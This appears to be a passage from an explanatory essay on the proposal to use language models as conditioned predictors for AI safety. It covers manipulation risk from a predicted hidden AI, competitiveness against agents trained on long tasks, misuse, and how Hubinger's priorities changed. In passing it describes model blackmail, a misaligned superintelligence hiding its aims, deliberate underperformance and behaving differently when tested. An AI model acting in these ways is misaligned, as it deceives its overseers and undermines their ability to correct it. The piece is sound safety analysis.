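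Another assumption is that the predictor's beliefs about how common misaligned AI is are accurate. A predictor that wrongly considered misaligned AI almost impossible would keep predicting human researchers even in a world full of misaligned AI. Developers may have some control over these beliefs, since Tice and colleagues dispute the common assumption that pre-training leaves a model neutral about how AI systems behave. But they didn't test whether changing the training text alters the probability a model gives to a hidden AI.

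Proponents can reply that some added risk is acceptable when time is short. As *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out, the risk from predictions does harm only in futures that would otherwise have gone well. If people have a 20% chance of success, a prediction with a 10% risk of manipulation is worthwhile if it raises their chance in the remaining cases above about 22%. If they already have a 90% chance, the same prediction can at best leave their overall chance unchanged.

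The reply seems to favour pessimists, who have less to lose, but many of them are pessimistic because they expect misaligned AI soon. A predictor trained on the same evidence may well predict the same, and then the risk of manipulation would be higher than 10%. The trade is most attractive to someone who fears running out of time but thinks a hidden AI is unlikely at present, which was roughly the view of Lucassen and Hubinger in 2022.

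### Agents, assistants and careless users

Whether predictors can compete with other kinds of AI depends partly on where a model's abilities come from. In 2023, developers spent the vast majority of their computing on pre-training, and Hubinger and colleagues guessed that later training mainly directed abilities the model already had. If so, careful conditioning would take only modestly more resources than developers were already using. A footnote adds that "all bets are off" if another method displaced this approach to training.

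Pre-training is still the foundation, but the training that follows it has changed a lot. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, given in December 2025, Gleave noted that extensive training to improve a model's reasoning had emerged only in September 2024 and that reasoning models were already integral to everyday use. The comparisons of base and trained models leave unsettled whether this training creates new abilities. Even if it only selects existing ones, developers who refuse to use it get models that perform much worse on a first attempt.

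Hubinger worries most about training AIs on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because an AI that could run a company would be worth a lot of money. Such tasks reward acquiring resources and power, and he expects enough of this training to produce a coherent agent with its own goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three dangers he considered. In November 2025 he thought that developers had done little of this training so far, and that most training still brought out characters the base model could already portray. He gave Vending-Bench, a test in which a model tries to make money running a business over a long period, as an example of where things were heading.

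Hubinger and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in their 2023 paper. They argued that a predictor can supply plans, which are much of what makes agents useful, by predicting people who plan. It also has to manage its own computation efficiently, because it can't model the entire world to predict tomorrow's forum posts. They admitted that predictors waste some capacity on details such as synonyms and formatting, and suggested that a condition could fix the format in advance. These replies are fairly convincing for written work but weaker for projects that depend on trial and error, because an agent can run an experiment and read the result, while a predictor has to guess it.

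Another commercial problem is that a model predicting a helpful human will falsely tell customers who ask that it is human. Developers could have it predict a person pretending to be an AI, or use a second model to rewrite the answers. Hubinger and colleagues worried that the conditions for such arrangements might be so strange that the predictor would infer it was predicting an AI after all. Hudson's critic expected useful models to need some understanding that they are AI systems, and thought that a model that inferred this might lower its performance to the level it associates with AI, such as that of GPT-3.5.

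Even if predictors were competitive, somebody would probably use them badly. Hubinger and colleagues expected other developers to copy the leader's proven training method, because training a model differently is expensive, but trying a different prompt costs almost nothing. A rival might ask a predictor for too much, or a member of the careful team might use it to look up future share prices or learn about their great-grandchildren. A government or terrorist group might ask it for weapon designs from a world at war. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether planning is worthwhile, given that someone else will almost certainly make such a mistake first.

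Hubinger and colleagues argue that the leading developers must quickly do something that reduces the danger for everyone, such as greatly advancing safety research or improving coordination. But they must also act with restraint, because each unusual action that people take on a predictor's advice suggests something odd is going on and slightly raises the probability that later predictors assign to a manipulative AI. A group that acted boldly on its early predictions would be less able to use later ones, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects.

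### Where the original group stands now

Hudson wrote in April 2024 that the paper had received a mostly positive but muted response, and that even its other contributors had mostly moved on to other subjects. Hudson considered the arguments as strong as ever, and had turned to the problem of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Hudson thought the largest remaining risk might be that nobody uses the approach. Software that proposes actions and evaluates their predicted results is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, so the first laboratory with a superhuman predictor could easily choose to build an agent instead.

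The description of language models as conditioned predictors has held up better than the plan to use them for safety. One commenter on Hudson's post still expected a predictor that predicts a deceptive AI to be one of the major future problems. The critic who found the safety proposal extremely dubious also liked the idea that models might generalise somewhat like conditioned predictors even after reinforcement learning, and that developers might adjust their training accordingly.

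Hubinger's 2025 post gives an example in which a model can portray four characters. Two are AI systems of less than human ability, one aligned and one misaligned, with traits drawn from fiction. The other two are superintelligences, one aligned and one misaligned, based on the model's guess about how real ones would behave. A weak model portrays superintelligences badly, so reinforcement learning favours the fictional characters, which score better. As the underlying predictor improves, its portrayals of a superintelligence begin to score higher than the fictional characters.

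He thinks that much of the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from something close to the fictional misaligned AI and is easy to detect. A misaligned superintelligence would be much better at hiding. The argument dates from the group's earlier work and is a version of the usefulness-plausibility tradeoff in which the condition is a reward for excellent work instead of a prompt. The best explanation for excellent work is that its author is an AI.

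The remedy has changed, however. Hubinger's list of research priorities includes ways to look inside models, to oversee systems more capable than people, and to give a model a robustly good character. It doesn't include predicting human researchers in a world without AI. He wants the aligned character to make up as much as possible of the range that a model draws on, so he accepts that the predicted author will be an AI and tries to choose which one. Jermyn co-authored *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested training of this kind. Neither has renounced the 2023 proposal in these works, but they have worked on making the predicted AI trustworthy instead of keeping the model from predicting an AI.

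### What the disagreement turns on

The dispute would be much smaller if researchers knew how strong predictors account for improbable conditions. The 2023 paper suggests prompting a model with the premise that somebody has produced something very advanced, such as molecular nanotechnology, and checking whether it attributes the work to people or AI systems. Researchers could also give it expert and amateur work on many tasks and test whether it attributes the better work to whichever group, humans or AI systems, is actually better at each task. Users would have some basis for knowing which world the model was predicting if its answers changed smoothly with the difficulty of the achievement and stayed the same when the wording changed. If the answers depended mostly on wording, Hudson's critic would be right that careful conditioning amounts to trial and error.

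The probability that a predictor assigns to a hidden AI matters at least as much, because it limits how improbable a condition can safely be. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of this probability, and a predictor asked for it may answer as a person would instead of giving its own estimate. Examining the model's internals might work better. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can behave better when it detects that developers are testing it, but has no clear way to avoid representing the test internally.

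The remaining question is timing, which proponents control least. The proposal is useful only if predictors can do research as well as the best humans before agents trained on long tasks make them obsolete or cause a disaster. Hubinger judged a year ago that such training had barely begun, and he expected the commercial pressure to continue.
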